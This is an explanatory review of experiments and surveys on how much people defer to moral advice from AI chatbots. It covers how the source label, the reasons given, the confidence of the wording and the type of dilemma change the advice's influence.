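# How framing and presentation affect people's deference to AI moral advice

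## What counts as deferring to an AI on a moral question, and how is it measured?

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text to produce text. People ask these chatbots for moral advice, meaning a recommendation, with or without reasons, about what someone ought to do where right and wrong are at stake. Since the early 2020s, researchers have run experiments on how much such advice changes people's minds, and on whether the effect depends on how the chatbot words it or who people think wrote it.

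One dilemma in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) is an everyday conflict between self-interest and duty to others. Someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would fetch $300 online. Participants in the UK read this along with four sentences of advice from an LLM. One version argued for selling online, on the grounds that the extra $100 could go towards education or newer equipment and the uncle would probably understand. The other argued for keeping the promise, on the grounds that this builds trust and the uncle's gratitude would be worth more than the money.

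A person defers to an adviser when they adopt a view because the adviser holds it, not because they have judged the reasons for it. Suppose a participant reads the second text and concludes that the seller should keep the promise. The participant may have been persuaded by thinking about what breaking a promise does to a family. But if they thought only that the conclusion was probably right because the chatbot recommended it, they deferred. Most people also defer on physics. They accept that there are more than four phases of matter because a physicist told them, without checking.

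Reasons, by contrast, can change your mind even when the adviser has no authority. Landes and colleagues give the example of a friend who knows nothing about your taste in bikes but reminds you that you only want one for a flat, paved ride to work. You give up the idea of buying an expensive mountain bike because you can see for yourself that it makes no sense.

The two can mix. A participant might find the argument about trust fairly good and also give the chatbot's verdict some weight of its own. Philosophers disagree about whether to call this deference. On a strict view, people defer only when the adviser's word overrides whatever other reasons they have; Landes and colleagues take a looser view, on which it is enough that the adviser's word carries considerable weight. The choice matters for reading the experiments, since a shift of a few points on a slider would rarely count as deference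 in the strict sense. (Whether deferring on moral questions is wrong is a separate dispute.)

Experiments directly measure the influence of advice, which is the difference it makes to people's judgments or choices, whether they defer to the adviser or are persuaded by its reasons. Researchers have to infer deference. If people defer to an adviser because they regard it as an authority, a more credible adviser should influence them more. If they are responding mainly to the verdict, removing the reasons should reduce the advice's influence only slightly.

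### How many people ask

Surveys give only a rough idea of how many people bring moral questions to chatbots, because they mostly measure related uses. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and 44% used ChatGPT, up from 34% in 2025. One in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support.

A second survey asked more directly about personal advice. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) found in May 2026 that 27% of US adults who use the internet turn to chatbots for social or emotional purposes, a group that includes people who just want to be amused. Of this group, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), the Elon University group behind the survey. That is about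 one in seven internet-using adults. Social or emotional use was more common among the young, with 36% of adults under 30 reporting it, against 14% of those aged 65 and over.

Conversation logs are better evidence than people's memories of what they did. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on about 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026, each from a different user. An automated classifier judged that roughly 6% of them sought personal guidance, meaning that users asked what they should do in their own lives. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of these. Ethics was one of five categories sharing the rest, so questions that people pose as moral ones are a small minority. This probably understates the number with a moral side, because the classifier filed each conversation under its most prominent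 topic, and a moral question involving money could easily end up under money.

### The standard designs

The simplest design randomly assigns participants to read either the case for keeping the promise or the case for selling online. Everyone then gives a judgment, and the researchers compare the groups. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the advice. Landes and colleagues ran their first study this way, with 189 participants, six everyday dilemmas and a slider from the self-interested option to the altruistic one. This design cannot show which individuals the advice influenced. Without another group that reads no advice, it also cannot show whether one text pulled judgments up or the other pushed them down.

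Asking people before and after the advice deals with the first problem. In their second study, Landes and colleagues had participants judge the laptop case, or a similar one about a used car, alongside five filler dilemmas. The participants then spent some time with a chatbot and saw the same case again, this time with advice. The drawback is that people like to look consistent, so they may change their answers less than someone who hadn't already given one would. Some will also guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. Giving different participants opposite advice helps, because any drift caused merely by answering twice should then appear in both groups.

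A third design keeps the text the same and changes the source label, which tells people whether the advice comes from an AI or a human. Landes and colleagues attributed their LLM's sentences either to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, attributed ChatGPT's answers either to the chatbot or to an unnamed moral adviser, after removing any wording that would identify the chatbot. Since the words are identical, any difference in influence comes from what people believe about the source. This only works if people notice the label. Krügel and colleagues analysed only participants who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was, so their results cover only attentive readers.

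These designs can measure quite different outcomes. A participant can rate how trustworthy the chatbot is, judge what someone selling a laptop to an uncle should do, or, in principle, make such a sale themselves. Stated trust, judgment and behaviour may not change together, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

### Two measures of influence

Where people answer on a numerical scale, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

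weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment)

In an invented example, a participant starts at 40 on a scale from 0 (certainly sell online) to 100 (certainly keep the promise). An adviser says 80, and the participant moves to 50. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.25, so the participant moved a quarter of the way towards the adviser's rating. A value of 0 means the advice made no difference, and 1 means the participant adopted the adviser's rating. The weight is undefined if the participant agreed with the adviser from the start, because the formula then divides by zero.

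The measure comes from research on estimates and forecasts, and it fits moral advice a little awkwardly because chatbots give verdicts such as "keep your promise" rather than numbers such as 80. A researcher can code that verdict as 100, but then the same ten-point move gives 10/60, or about 0.17. So it is often cleaner to report the shift in points, as Landes and colleagues do.

For yes/no verdicts, the measure is the share of people who agree with an option when advised for it, minus the share who agree with it when advised against it. Suppose 100 people read advice to keep the promise, and 70 of them then say the seller should keep it. Another 100 read advice to sell online instead, and 45 of them say the seller should keep the promise. The influence of the advice is 70 − 45 = 25 percentage points. Zero would mean no net influence, and a negative number would mean the advice backfired.

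The 25-point difference can combine two unequal effects. If 65 in 100 people favour keeping the promise with no advice, then the advice to keep it added only 5 points, while the advice to sell took away 20. The difference is also a net figure, so a few people may have moved against the advice while more moved with it. It would be the same whether people copied the verdict or were convinced by the argument.

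### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Much of this method and two common terms come from experiments that predate chatbots and had almost nothing to do with morality. Algorithm aversion means preferring or trusting a human over an algorithm that does as well or better. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm rather than a person.

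Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to play an admissions officer at a business school and predict how well real past students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw how far off each one was, some made forecasts themselves and got the same feedback, some did both, and a control group did neither. Then everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus. In other studies, participants ranked US states by airline passengers, or chose between the model and another person.

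Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's on the students and 90–97% more on the airline passengers. Even so, participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This held even for people who had seen it beat the human, though in one of the smaller studies the effect within that group was not statistically significant. Seeing a human make larger errors did not put people off the human as much. The finding is therefore about how people react to an algorithm's mistakes and does not show a general dislike of algorithms.

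Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, pointed out that later writers had often missed that control participants in the earlier experiments, who had seen no errors, chose the model more often than the human. To test the label's effect directly, they asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth. Half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. The pattern recurred when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they guessed how much one stranger would like another (0.38 against 0.26). It weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professional forecasters.

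It is unclear how much of the research on forecasting and estimation should carry over to moral advice. The aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found depends on people seeing how forecasts turn out, and people get no such feedback on moral advice. Estimation tasks also have a standard for how much weight advice deserves. Someone who hears one randomly chosen peer's estimate should usually move about halfway toward it, and people typically move only 30–35% of the way. Moral questions have no comparable standard, so a high weight of advice is not in itself a mistake.

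### The trolley cases

Alongside everyday dilemmas, researchers use sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether to harm one person in order to save several. The best known is the trolley problem, which goes back to the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the bridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path, which stops the trolley but kills the stranger.

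Utilitarian advice is to do what brings the best overall outcome, even if it harms someone. Here that means throwing the switch and pushing the stranger, since five lives outweigh one. Deontological advice is to keep to a moral rule or duty, even if the outcome is worse. On the bridge, that means not pushing the stranger, because pushing would use a person merely as a means to save others. The switch is less clear-cut for deontologists, many of whom think it is permissible to divert the trolley because the one death is a side effect.

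Most people accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the stranger. This affects measurements of deference, because advice to push could change more people's answers than advice against pushing, which most people already agree with.

Trolley cases give yes/no answers that researchers can compare with decades of earlier results, but hardly anyone has to make such a choice. Landes and colleagues argue that people are far more likely to ask a chatbot about obligations to family, or about whether to put themselves first. The kind of advice also differs, because the argument for selling the laptop online appeals to the seller's own gain and is not utilitarian.

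### What can vary in the presentation

Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, sorted about 120 articles by features of the adviser, the person receiving the advice and the situation. A designer or experimenter can change the features of chatbot moral advice listed below without changing the recommendation. In every example, the chatbot advises the seller to keep the promise.

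- The source label: the same sentences appear under the name of a chatbot or of a philosopher.
- The reasons: the chatbot gives a bare verdict, or adds an argument about trust.
- The confidence of the wording: "you should definitely keep your promise", or a version with hedging (wording that signals uncertainty), such as "it may be better to keep it".
- Signs of authority: the introduction mentions expertise or a good track record, or leaves them out.
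- Friendliness: the reply opens with warmth and sympathy, or goes straight to the answer.
- Agreement with the user: the seller has already said which way they lean, and the reply endorses it. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or approve of its user regardless of merit.

It is hard to change one of these without changing something else. An argument makes a reply longer, and length alone might make it look more considered. So for the version of the laptop advice without reasons, Landes and colleagues had the LLM follow its verdict with a neutral restatement of the dilemma, so that the text was about as long as the version with an argument.

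## Do people say they want moral advice from an AI?

Before seeing any advice, most people say they would rather take moral advice from a human than from an AI. They also report trusting an AI adviser less than a human who gives the same advice for the same reason. The preference for humans is much weaker among people who can see the advice, though some of that difference seems to depend on exactly what researchers ask.

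### Deciding and advising

Before chatbots became common, psychologists mostly asked whether machines should make moral decisions at all. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) covers life-and-death choices in driving, law, medicine and war. In its first study, participants read that either a human driver or a computer program would make such choices in a new car, and rated how acceptable this was on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.33 for the human driver and 2.80 for the program.

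To test whether people objected to the machine only because they expected it to decide badly, Bigman and Gray told some participants how things turned out. In one story, a boy at risk of paralysis has a dangerous operation and recovers fully. Participants still found it less acceptable for a computer system called HealthComp to have decided on the operation (2.71) than for a doctor to have done so (3.43).

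Bigman and Gray explain the aversion by arguing that people think moral decisions require a mind that can both think and feel. Participants rated machines as poor thinkers and as almost incapable of feeling, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the aversion. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because in most of the studies the researchers measured beliefs about machine minds without changing them. When they gave HealthComp an expressive voice and had it describe its own emotions, participants credited it with somewhat more feeling (1.95 out of 5, up from 1.14) but were not significantly more willing to let it decide.

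Bigman and Gray looked only briefly at machines that give advice and leave the decision to a person. They asked 100 people who should decide about the boy's operation. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with a recommendation from HealthComp. So people can object to a machine deciding and still welcome its advice, although almost a third wanted no machine involved. HealthComp was also quite unlike a chatbot, since the story introduced it as a statistics-based system and participants saw none of its reasoning.

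### Trust in artificial moral advisers

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, asked about advice directly in four studies with 2,604 people in the UK. In the first study, participants gave their own view of a sacrificial dilemma, then read an adviser's utilitarian or deontological verdict with a one-sentence justification. Some participants were told that their advisers were human experts and others that they were AI systems, but the justifications were the same.

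Participants trusted the AI advisers less than human ones and were less willing to rely on them for other issues. They also said they would blame someone more for following an AI's advice. The same differences appeared in the second study. The differences were modest, and ratings of the AI advisers still tended to fall above the midpoint of the scale, so "distrust" here means less trust than people place in a human.

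Trust also depended on what the adviser recommended. Participants trusted utilitarian advisers less in dilemmas that resembled the bridge version of the trolley problem, such as one where a man hiding from enemy soldiers must decide whether to smother a crying baby so that the soldiers do not find the whole group. They trusted utilitarian advisers more in dilemmas that resembled the switch version, such as whether to redirect poisonous gas from a room with several patients into a room with one person.

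Much of this is because people trust advisers who agree with them. About 70% of participants favoured the sacrifice in the switch-like cases, compared with 42% in the bridge-like ones. But when Myers and Everett adjusted for whether participants agreed with the adviser, participants placed more trust in the advisers who rejected the sacrifice in both kinds of case.

Some utilitarian advice doesn't involve harming anyone. In the second study, one adviser recommended that a woman spend a week building houses for a charity instead of keeping her lonely, housebound mother company. Participants also trusted advisers less for this sort of advice, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for agreement. When the advice was to kill someone, the difference remained and was larger for human advisers than for AI ones.

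Myers and Everett suggest that people's general distrust of AI advisers comes partly from expecting an AI to be utilitarian. Participants were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice than when a human did. In the last study, 377 people saw how four unlabelled advisers had answered three versions of a dilemma, and 48.5% picked the consistently utilitarian one as most likely to be the AI. They trusted the consistently non-utilitarian adviser most. Agreeing with an AI's verdict also did less than agreeing with a human's to convince people that they would agree with the adviser next time, as if they thought a good answer from an AI was more likely to be a fluke.

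These results concern an imagined product, because Myers and Everett deliberately avoided anything that looked like ChatGPT. The results also rest on extreme cases and very short justifications. The preference for human advisers seems to hold outside the UK. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, also found that people trusted human advisers more, although they still moved their judgments towards the AI's advice.

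### Before and after reading the advice

People who rate an adviser they know little about have to imagine its usual advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used longer, real advice on real problems. The study took 20 readers' letters from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers moral questions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote its own reply to each letter, with one of Appiah's replies as a guide to style. All the letters appeared after the model's release, so the model is unlikely to have learned from Appiah's answers to them.

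The main experiment had 642 participants in three groups. Each participant saw five of the letters.

| Group | What participants saw | What they had to choose | Share choosing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading (219 people) | The letter only | Whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| Sources named (211 people) | The letter and both replies, with their sources | Which reply was more useful to the letter-writer | 46.8% |
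| Sources hidden (212 people) | The letter and both replies, without their sources | Which reply was more useful to the letter-writer | 53.7% |

The jump from 27.4% to 46.8% is the most striking result and the hardest to interpret, because the question also changed. The people who had read nothing said whom they would like to hear from, while those who had read both replies said which text was more useful. People seem to have lost much of their aversion once they saw how good the AI's advice was, as Meincke and colleagues had predicted. But someone could easily find the AI's text more useful and still want to hear from a person, perhaps because a person has been through something similar or can answer for the advice afterwards. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the changed wording may explain part of the rise. It would have been cleaner to ask the people who had read both replies whom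 they would turn to next time.

The comparison between named and hidden sources avoids this problem because both groups answered the same question about the same texts, and participants were randomly assigned to see the sources or not. Naming the sources therefore lowered the AI's result by about seven percentage points. The effect is real but small, and far smaller than the 27.4% figure would suggest.

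Even this may not be due only to aversion to AI, because the labels also identified the human expert and could have raised the expert's standing, lowered the AI's, or both. Participants also rated each reply's usefulness from 1 to 7. In Meincke and colleagues' exploratory analysis of these ratings, the AI's replies averaged about 4.90 with sources named and 5.05 with them hidden, a difference too small to rule out chance. The expert's replies averaged about 5.18 with sources named and 4.94 with them hidden. These figures suggest that the labels raised the expert's standing at least as much as they lowered the AI's.

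Four of the 20 letters went against the trend. On these, people who had read the replies chose the AI less often than people who had read nothing. The four letters, including one about moving unattended beach gear, were less emotionally charged than the rest, and the expert had given clear instructions while the AI had been more abstract. Four letters are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they suggest that some readers wanted to be told what to do.

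### What blind ratings leave out

AI advice does well when people don't know its source. Meincke and colleagues ran a blind pilot study using the same letters, with 100 online participants, 69 business students and a panel of ethics scholars and clergy. Participants who rated replies one at a time found the AI's and Appiah's about equally useful. Those who compared the two directly preferred the AI's in 57% of cases. The preference was clearest among the online participants, at 59.6%. The scholars and clergy chose the AI's 55.5% of the time, but only 11 made this comparison, so the result is compatible with a preference either way.

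Meincke and colleagues describe earlier studies that point in the same direction. Howe and colleagues (2023) found that people could not tell ChatGPT's advice from that of professional advice columnists, and thought ChatGPT's was better. In a study by Aharoni and colleagues (2024), participants rated GPT-4's moral reasoning as more intelligent and more trustworthy, among other things, than that of undergraduate philosophy students. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that participants rated advice from a later model, GPT-4o, as more trustworthy and more correct than advice from either a representative sample of people or the Ethicist column.

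These results are in one respect stronger than they look, because the models are years old and newer ones are far more capable. But a high rating is not evidence that the advice was right. Most of these letters have no established right answer, and raters may reward fluent prose. Meincke and colleagues reduced differences in style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, but they could not separate the substance of the advice from how well it was written. The raters were also not in the letter-writers' position, so they had nothing to lose if the advice was bad.

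Hiding the source from participants also doesn't always work. Participants in Aharoni and colleagues' study could often tell which answers came from the AI, possibly because nobody had told the model to write like a human. When participants can tell, their beliefs about the source can affect their ratings.

Most importantly, blind ratings don't show whether people would accept the same advice if they knew it came from an AI. People who ask ChatGPT a question know that an AI is answering. Blind ratings are more relevant to advice that reaches people unlabelled, such as in a letter that someone drafted with a chatbot.

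### When people mind less

A good track record can overcome much of the aversion. In another of Bigman and Gray's studies, 201 people chose whether HealthComp or the doctor should decide about the boy's operation. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose HealthComp, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%. People could hardly get the same reassurance about a chatbot, because moral advice has no agreed success rate.

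The AI's role matters too. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) distinguished making moral decisions from moral compliance, which means upholding moral rules that someone else has set. They asked 302 US adults to imagine a clothing company that wanted to keep forced labour out of its supply chain but could make more money by being lax. In one version, the company had adopted outside labour standards and needed someone to apply them. In the other, it had no such standards and needed someone to work out what they should be. Participants then used a slider to show whether they thought a human called Everett (0) or an AI called Evalu8 (100) would produce more ethical outcomes.

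The average answer was 46.9 for applying the standards and 34.5 for setting them, where 50 is an even split and lower numbers favor the human. On average, people clearly preferred the human for setting standards. For applying them, answers varied so widely that the average is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. When asked why, 35% of those who read about applying standards mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who read about setting them. People who read about setting standards more often said that moral questions need a human.

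Four other studies by Nyilasy and colleagues gave more favourable results for AI, but they mainly measured how willing people were to buy from a company. In one, people were slightly more willing to buy athletic shoes from a firm that used an AI to check its ethical standards than from one that used an executive (4.88 against 4.53 out of 7). The scenarios mentioned financial incentives to cut corners, which an executive might share, so an AI might have less of an advantage over a human with nothing to gain.

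It is also unclear whether motives explain the result. Nyilasy and colleagues told some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put money ahead of ethics. They expected this to remove the AI's small advantage, but it made people less willing to buy in both cases and left the advantage about the same. They respond that participants still attributed worse motives to the human. The ratings support this, but it means the study did not test the explanation as planned.

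None of these participants received any advice, so applying the finding to chatbots takes some guesswork. If the distinction carries over, people should be more comfortable asking a chatbot whether accepting a client's gift breaks their employer's rules than asking whether it would be wrong to accept the gift when there are no rules.

### Religious belief

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys of US adults, with 695 participants in all. In both, the more religious people said they were, the more often they reported asking chatbots for moral advice (correlations of 0.21 and 0.27). The link was a little stronger for how often people prayed and attended services (0.31 and 0.33), and it held after adjusting for age, education, income, social status and politics. Religious practice still accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how often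 people said they asked. Two episodes described in the paper might suggest that religious people would avoid such advice. Pope Leo XIV has warned against relying on AI as an oracle, and an AI "priest" on the website Catholic.com lost its clerical title within two days of its launch, after a public backlash.

The main reason seems to be that religious people seek more moral advice in general. Those who prayed and attended services more often also turned more often to 13 other sources that were neither religious nor AI. They were also somewhat more likely to see chatbots as trusted moral authorities. Accounting for these and related attitudes left less than a tenth of the link in the first survey and about 30% in the second. So religious people seem to be adding chatbots to the sources they already consult, with little sign that they are replacing those sources.

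Some of the pattern could be an artefact of the questionnaire. Participants reported prayer, attendance and advice-seeking on the same seven-point scale, from never to once a day or more, so people who tend to pick high numbers would score high on all three. Zheng and colleagues conclude that believers are receptive because of their religiosity, but a survey taken at one moment can't establish that cause. They also note that asking a chatbot for advice is not the same as following it.

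Some experimental evidence suggests that religious thoughts can affect attitudes to AI, but it concerns non-moral advice. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes eight experiments by Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright. People who had been thinking about God were more willing to accept an AI's recommendations, for example about which film to watch.

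A survey by the Christian research firm Barna covers topics closer to those people take to clergy. *Christians Are Turning to Artificial Intelligence for Spiritual Guidance, Survey Finds*, from 99.5 The Word, reports that 54% of practising Christians would completely or somewhat trust an AI's advice on a sense of meaning or purpose, and 48% would trust it on growing spiritually. More, 62%, would trust it on becoming financially stable.

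## Does AI advice change people's moral judgments?

Moral advice from an AI changes people's judgments, at least in experiments where they judge a hypothetical case right after reading the advice. This happens even when they know the advice comes from an AI and say they trust it less than human advice. The effect ranges from about ten percentage points to enough to reverse the majority view.

### Contradictory advice from ChatGPT

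In December 2022, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) ran an early experiment, described in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. They asked the chatbot differently worded versions of the same question, such as "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?", starting a new conversation each time. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that ChatGPT first argued for the sacrifice, but took either side as they rephrased and repeated the question. They kept three answers for the sacrifice and three against, and describe the arguments in all six as well phrased but not very deep.

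A week later, they recruited 1,851 US residents. Each participant read either the switch or the bridge version of the trolley problem and one of the six answers. Some participants learned that the answer came from ChatGPT, a chatbot that "uses deep learning to talk like a human". Others saw the same text attributed to an unspecified moral adviser. Everyone then judged whether the sacrifice was right.

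On the bridge, these were the shares who approved of pushing the stranger:

| Stated source | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Influence of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 percentage points |
| Moral adviser | 72% | 17% | 55 percentage points |

In the footbridge version of the trolley problem, most participants approved of pushing after reading advice to push, although most people normally reject it. Advice also clearly affected judgments in the switch version, whichever source participants thought it came from.

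Krügel and colleagues based these percentages on only the 767 participants (41% of those recruited) who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice, as they had planned in advance. That makes sense if the question is how people respond to advice they have taken in. But people who skim are probably influenced less, so the figures may overstate the effect on an average reader. And if people remember advice better when they agree with it, excluding those who forgot it would also make the advice look more persuasive than it was.

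Wolff's (2026) doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, *What Should (A)I Do?*, cites Coleman and colleagues (2025) as evidence that recent LLMs give more stable and consistent moral judgments. This makes the finding about ChatGPT's inconsistency dated, but not the finding about its influence, because the researchers mainly used the contradictory answers to get a text for each side. A consistent chatbot could have a larger effect on public opinion, because it would push all its users the same way instead of in random directions. Krügel and colleagues expected that developers could easily train ChatGPT to handle the trolley problem more carefully. They were less hopeful about everyday dilemmas, which are more varied and harder for a chatbot to recognise.

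### Do people notice the influence?

Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said they would. This figure alone doesn't show that any of them were mistaken. The advice could produce a gap of 38 percentage points between two equal groups by changing the minds of only 38 people in every 200, or 19%, which is close to the 20% who did not say their judgment would have been the same.

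The better evidence comes from a check that Krügel and colleagues ran on these answers. They worked out what each participant would have judged without advice, by the participant's own account, keeping the judgments of those who said they would have judged the same and reversing the others. If people could tell how the advice had affected them, these corrected judgments should have been about the same whichever advice they had read. But the corrected judgments still differed with the advice, in both trolley cases and for both stated sources. The correction significantly shrank the gap only in the bridge case when the advice was attributed to a moral adviser.

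This means many of the people who said they would have judged differently were probably not the ones the advice had swayed. Some may have misread the question, and it is hard for anyone to say what they would have thought without first reading an argument. Still, if the answers are mostly guesswork, asking people is a poor way to find out whether a chatbot has influenced them.

Participants were somewhat more willing to suspect that the advice had influenced others than that it had influenced their own judgment. Only 67% thought the other participants would have made the same judgment without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

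### Everyday dilemmas

Most people are unfamiliar with trolley cases, so they may have no settled view for the advice to change. The first study by Landes and colleagues used more familiar situations, such as selling a laptop to an uncle or deciding whether to skip a birthday party to see a favourite band. The 189 participants read altruistic or self-interested advice on six of these situations. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote all the advice, but it was attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher.

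Participants who read the self-interested advice answered about 13 points closer to the self-interested end of a 100-point slider. The stated source of the advice did not significantly change this effect. Among participants who believed the advice came from ChatGPT, the effect was statistically significant in only three of the six dilemmas, even on a lenient test that looked only for shifts in the expected direction.

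Participants did, however, rate the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic. When the advice was self-interested, they trusted the two about equally. They thought the advice itself was equally good whichever adviser it was attributed to, which suggests that people can trust an adviser less without thinking its advice is worse.

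What they did mark down was the self-interested advice, which averaged 39.2 out of 100 for quality, against 78.9 for the altruistic advice. It is tempting to conclude that people followed advice they thought was bad. But the study had no group without advice, so the altruistic text could have done all the work. (A later study by Landes and colleagues, which recorded answers before and after the advice, suggests that the self-interested text does move people.)

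Wolff's second study supports the general finding with a larger set of twenty everyday dilemmas. Both altruistic and self-interested advice affected people's decisions, with no detectable difference between AI and human advisers. Wolff also varied whether the people in the dilemma were socially close or distant, which changed how persuasive the advice was overall but did not favour either kind of adviser.

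### Which advice moves people

Wolff's first study included a group that received no advice. The 1,168 German-speaking participants, mostly students, faced nine dilemmas. Those who received advice were told it came from the same adviser throughout, either an AI or a human moral expert, and each piece of advice was randomly either utilitarian or deontological. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, including the supposed human expert's. Each piece was a few cautiously worded sentences with a short justification.

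Deontological advice raised the chance of choosing the deontological option from about 42% to about 56% for a typical participant and dilemma. The odds of that choice (the chance of making it divided by the chance of not making it) rose by 75% when the advice supposedly came from an AI and by 78% when it supposedly came from a human. Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect, whichever source it supposedly came from.

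The advice had a modest influence overall. Participants' choices matched the AI's advice 54.8% of the time and the human's 54.1%. Because the direction of the advice was random, someone who ignored it would have matched it about half the time. The AI's figure therefore corresponds to a difference of about 10 percentage points between people advised one way and people advised the other, roughly a quarter of what Krügel and colleagues found for ChatGPT in the bridge dilemma. The cautious wording may be one reason. Another may be that two of the eight dilemmas in the final analysis were not moral ones (one was about taking a train or a bus), and it is unclear what deontological advice would mean there.

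*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* found the same pattern in 12 countries, where people moved towards an AI's advice especially when it was deontological. The gap in trust between human and AI advisers was also larger when the advice was utilitarian. So trust and influence seem to change together when the content of the advice changes, though often not when only the stated source changes.

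This is harder to reconcile with the bridge results, where advice to push seems to have been very effective. Wolff suggests that justifying utilitarian advice can backfire because the argument draws attention to the harm. But ChatGPT's answers in the bridge experiment also included arguments, so that can't be the whole explanation.

A simpler possibility is that utilitarian advice had fewer people to persuade in Wolff's study, because in four of the six moral dilemmas around three-quarters of the people without advice already chose the utilitarian option. In the bridge dilemma, most people start out against that option, so advice could change many more judgments. This probably isn't the full explanation either, since 61% of the group without advice chose the deontological option in the other two dilemmas. A cleaner test would use dilemmas on which people start out evenly split.

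### Changing a decision and choosing between advisers

People often ask for advice when they already lean one way. In Wolff's fourth study, participants first made a decision, then received advice from an AI or a human, then decided again. They were much less likely to stick to their decision when the advice opposed it, especially for utilitarian choices in sacrificial dilemmas and for everyday decisions in general. Again, AI and human advice had comparable effects.

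People who found the advice helpful were more likely to change their decision. Wolff treats helpfulness as a cause of the change, which is plausible, but changing their minds could also have given people a reason to call the advice helpful.

The third study gave participants advice from an AI and a human at the same time. Participants mostly followed the advice when the two agreed. When they disagreed, participants showed no general preference for the human and chose according to what the advice said and how helpful it seemed. This is a stricter test of whether the source matters than showing one adviser at a time, because participants could easily have settled disagreements by trusting the human.

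However, people who were more accepting of AI were more likely to take the AI's advice, and people who felt similar to the human adviser were more likely to take the human's. But in the first study, where each person had only one adviser, acceptance of AI did not predict whether people followed the advice. Perhaps attitudes to AI matter mostly when people have another adviser to turn to.

### Disliking AI but using its advice

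Investment experiments show a similar gap between people's attitudes to AI advice and its influence on them. *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"; Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes three experiments by the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes with more than 1,250 people. Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then decided how much to invest, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI, and could change the amount. They could win or lose real money.

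Participants gave the AI's advice about as much weight as the human's. In one experiment, Musso and Kappes also found that people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but were no less responsive to the AI's advice when they got it.

An earlier poster, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), complicates the idea that people strongly opposed to AI follow its advice anyway. It reports two advice-taking experiments, with 138 and 578 participants. In the first, the average preference was 56.8 on a scale where 50 meant indifference and 100 meant a strong preference for a human adviser, so the typical participant was not strongly opposed to AI. Those who strongly preferred one kind of adviser gave that adviser's advice more weight.

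The average weight of advice in that experiment was 0.43, meaning people moved a little under halfway towards the recommended investment. People therefore weren't just ignoring both sources, which would also have made the two look equal.

Findings about investment advice may not apply to moral advice, because people may see an AI as well suited to numbers and can profit from good investment advice even if they dislike its source. On their own, the investment results would be weak evidence about moral judgments. They are useful mainly because the moral experiments had similar results.

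### Is AI advice as influential as human advice?

Several of these studies found no significant difference between AI and human advice. This means only that the data are compatible with no difference. They may also be compatible with a large one, so showing that the two are equally influential would need more evidence.

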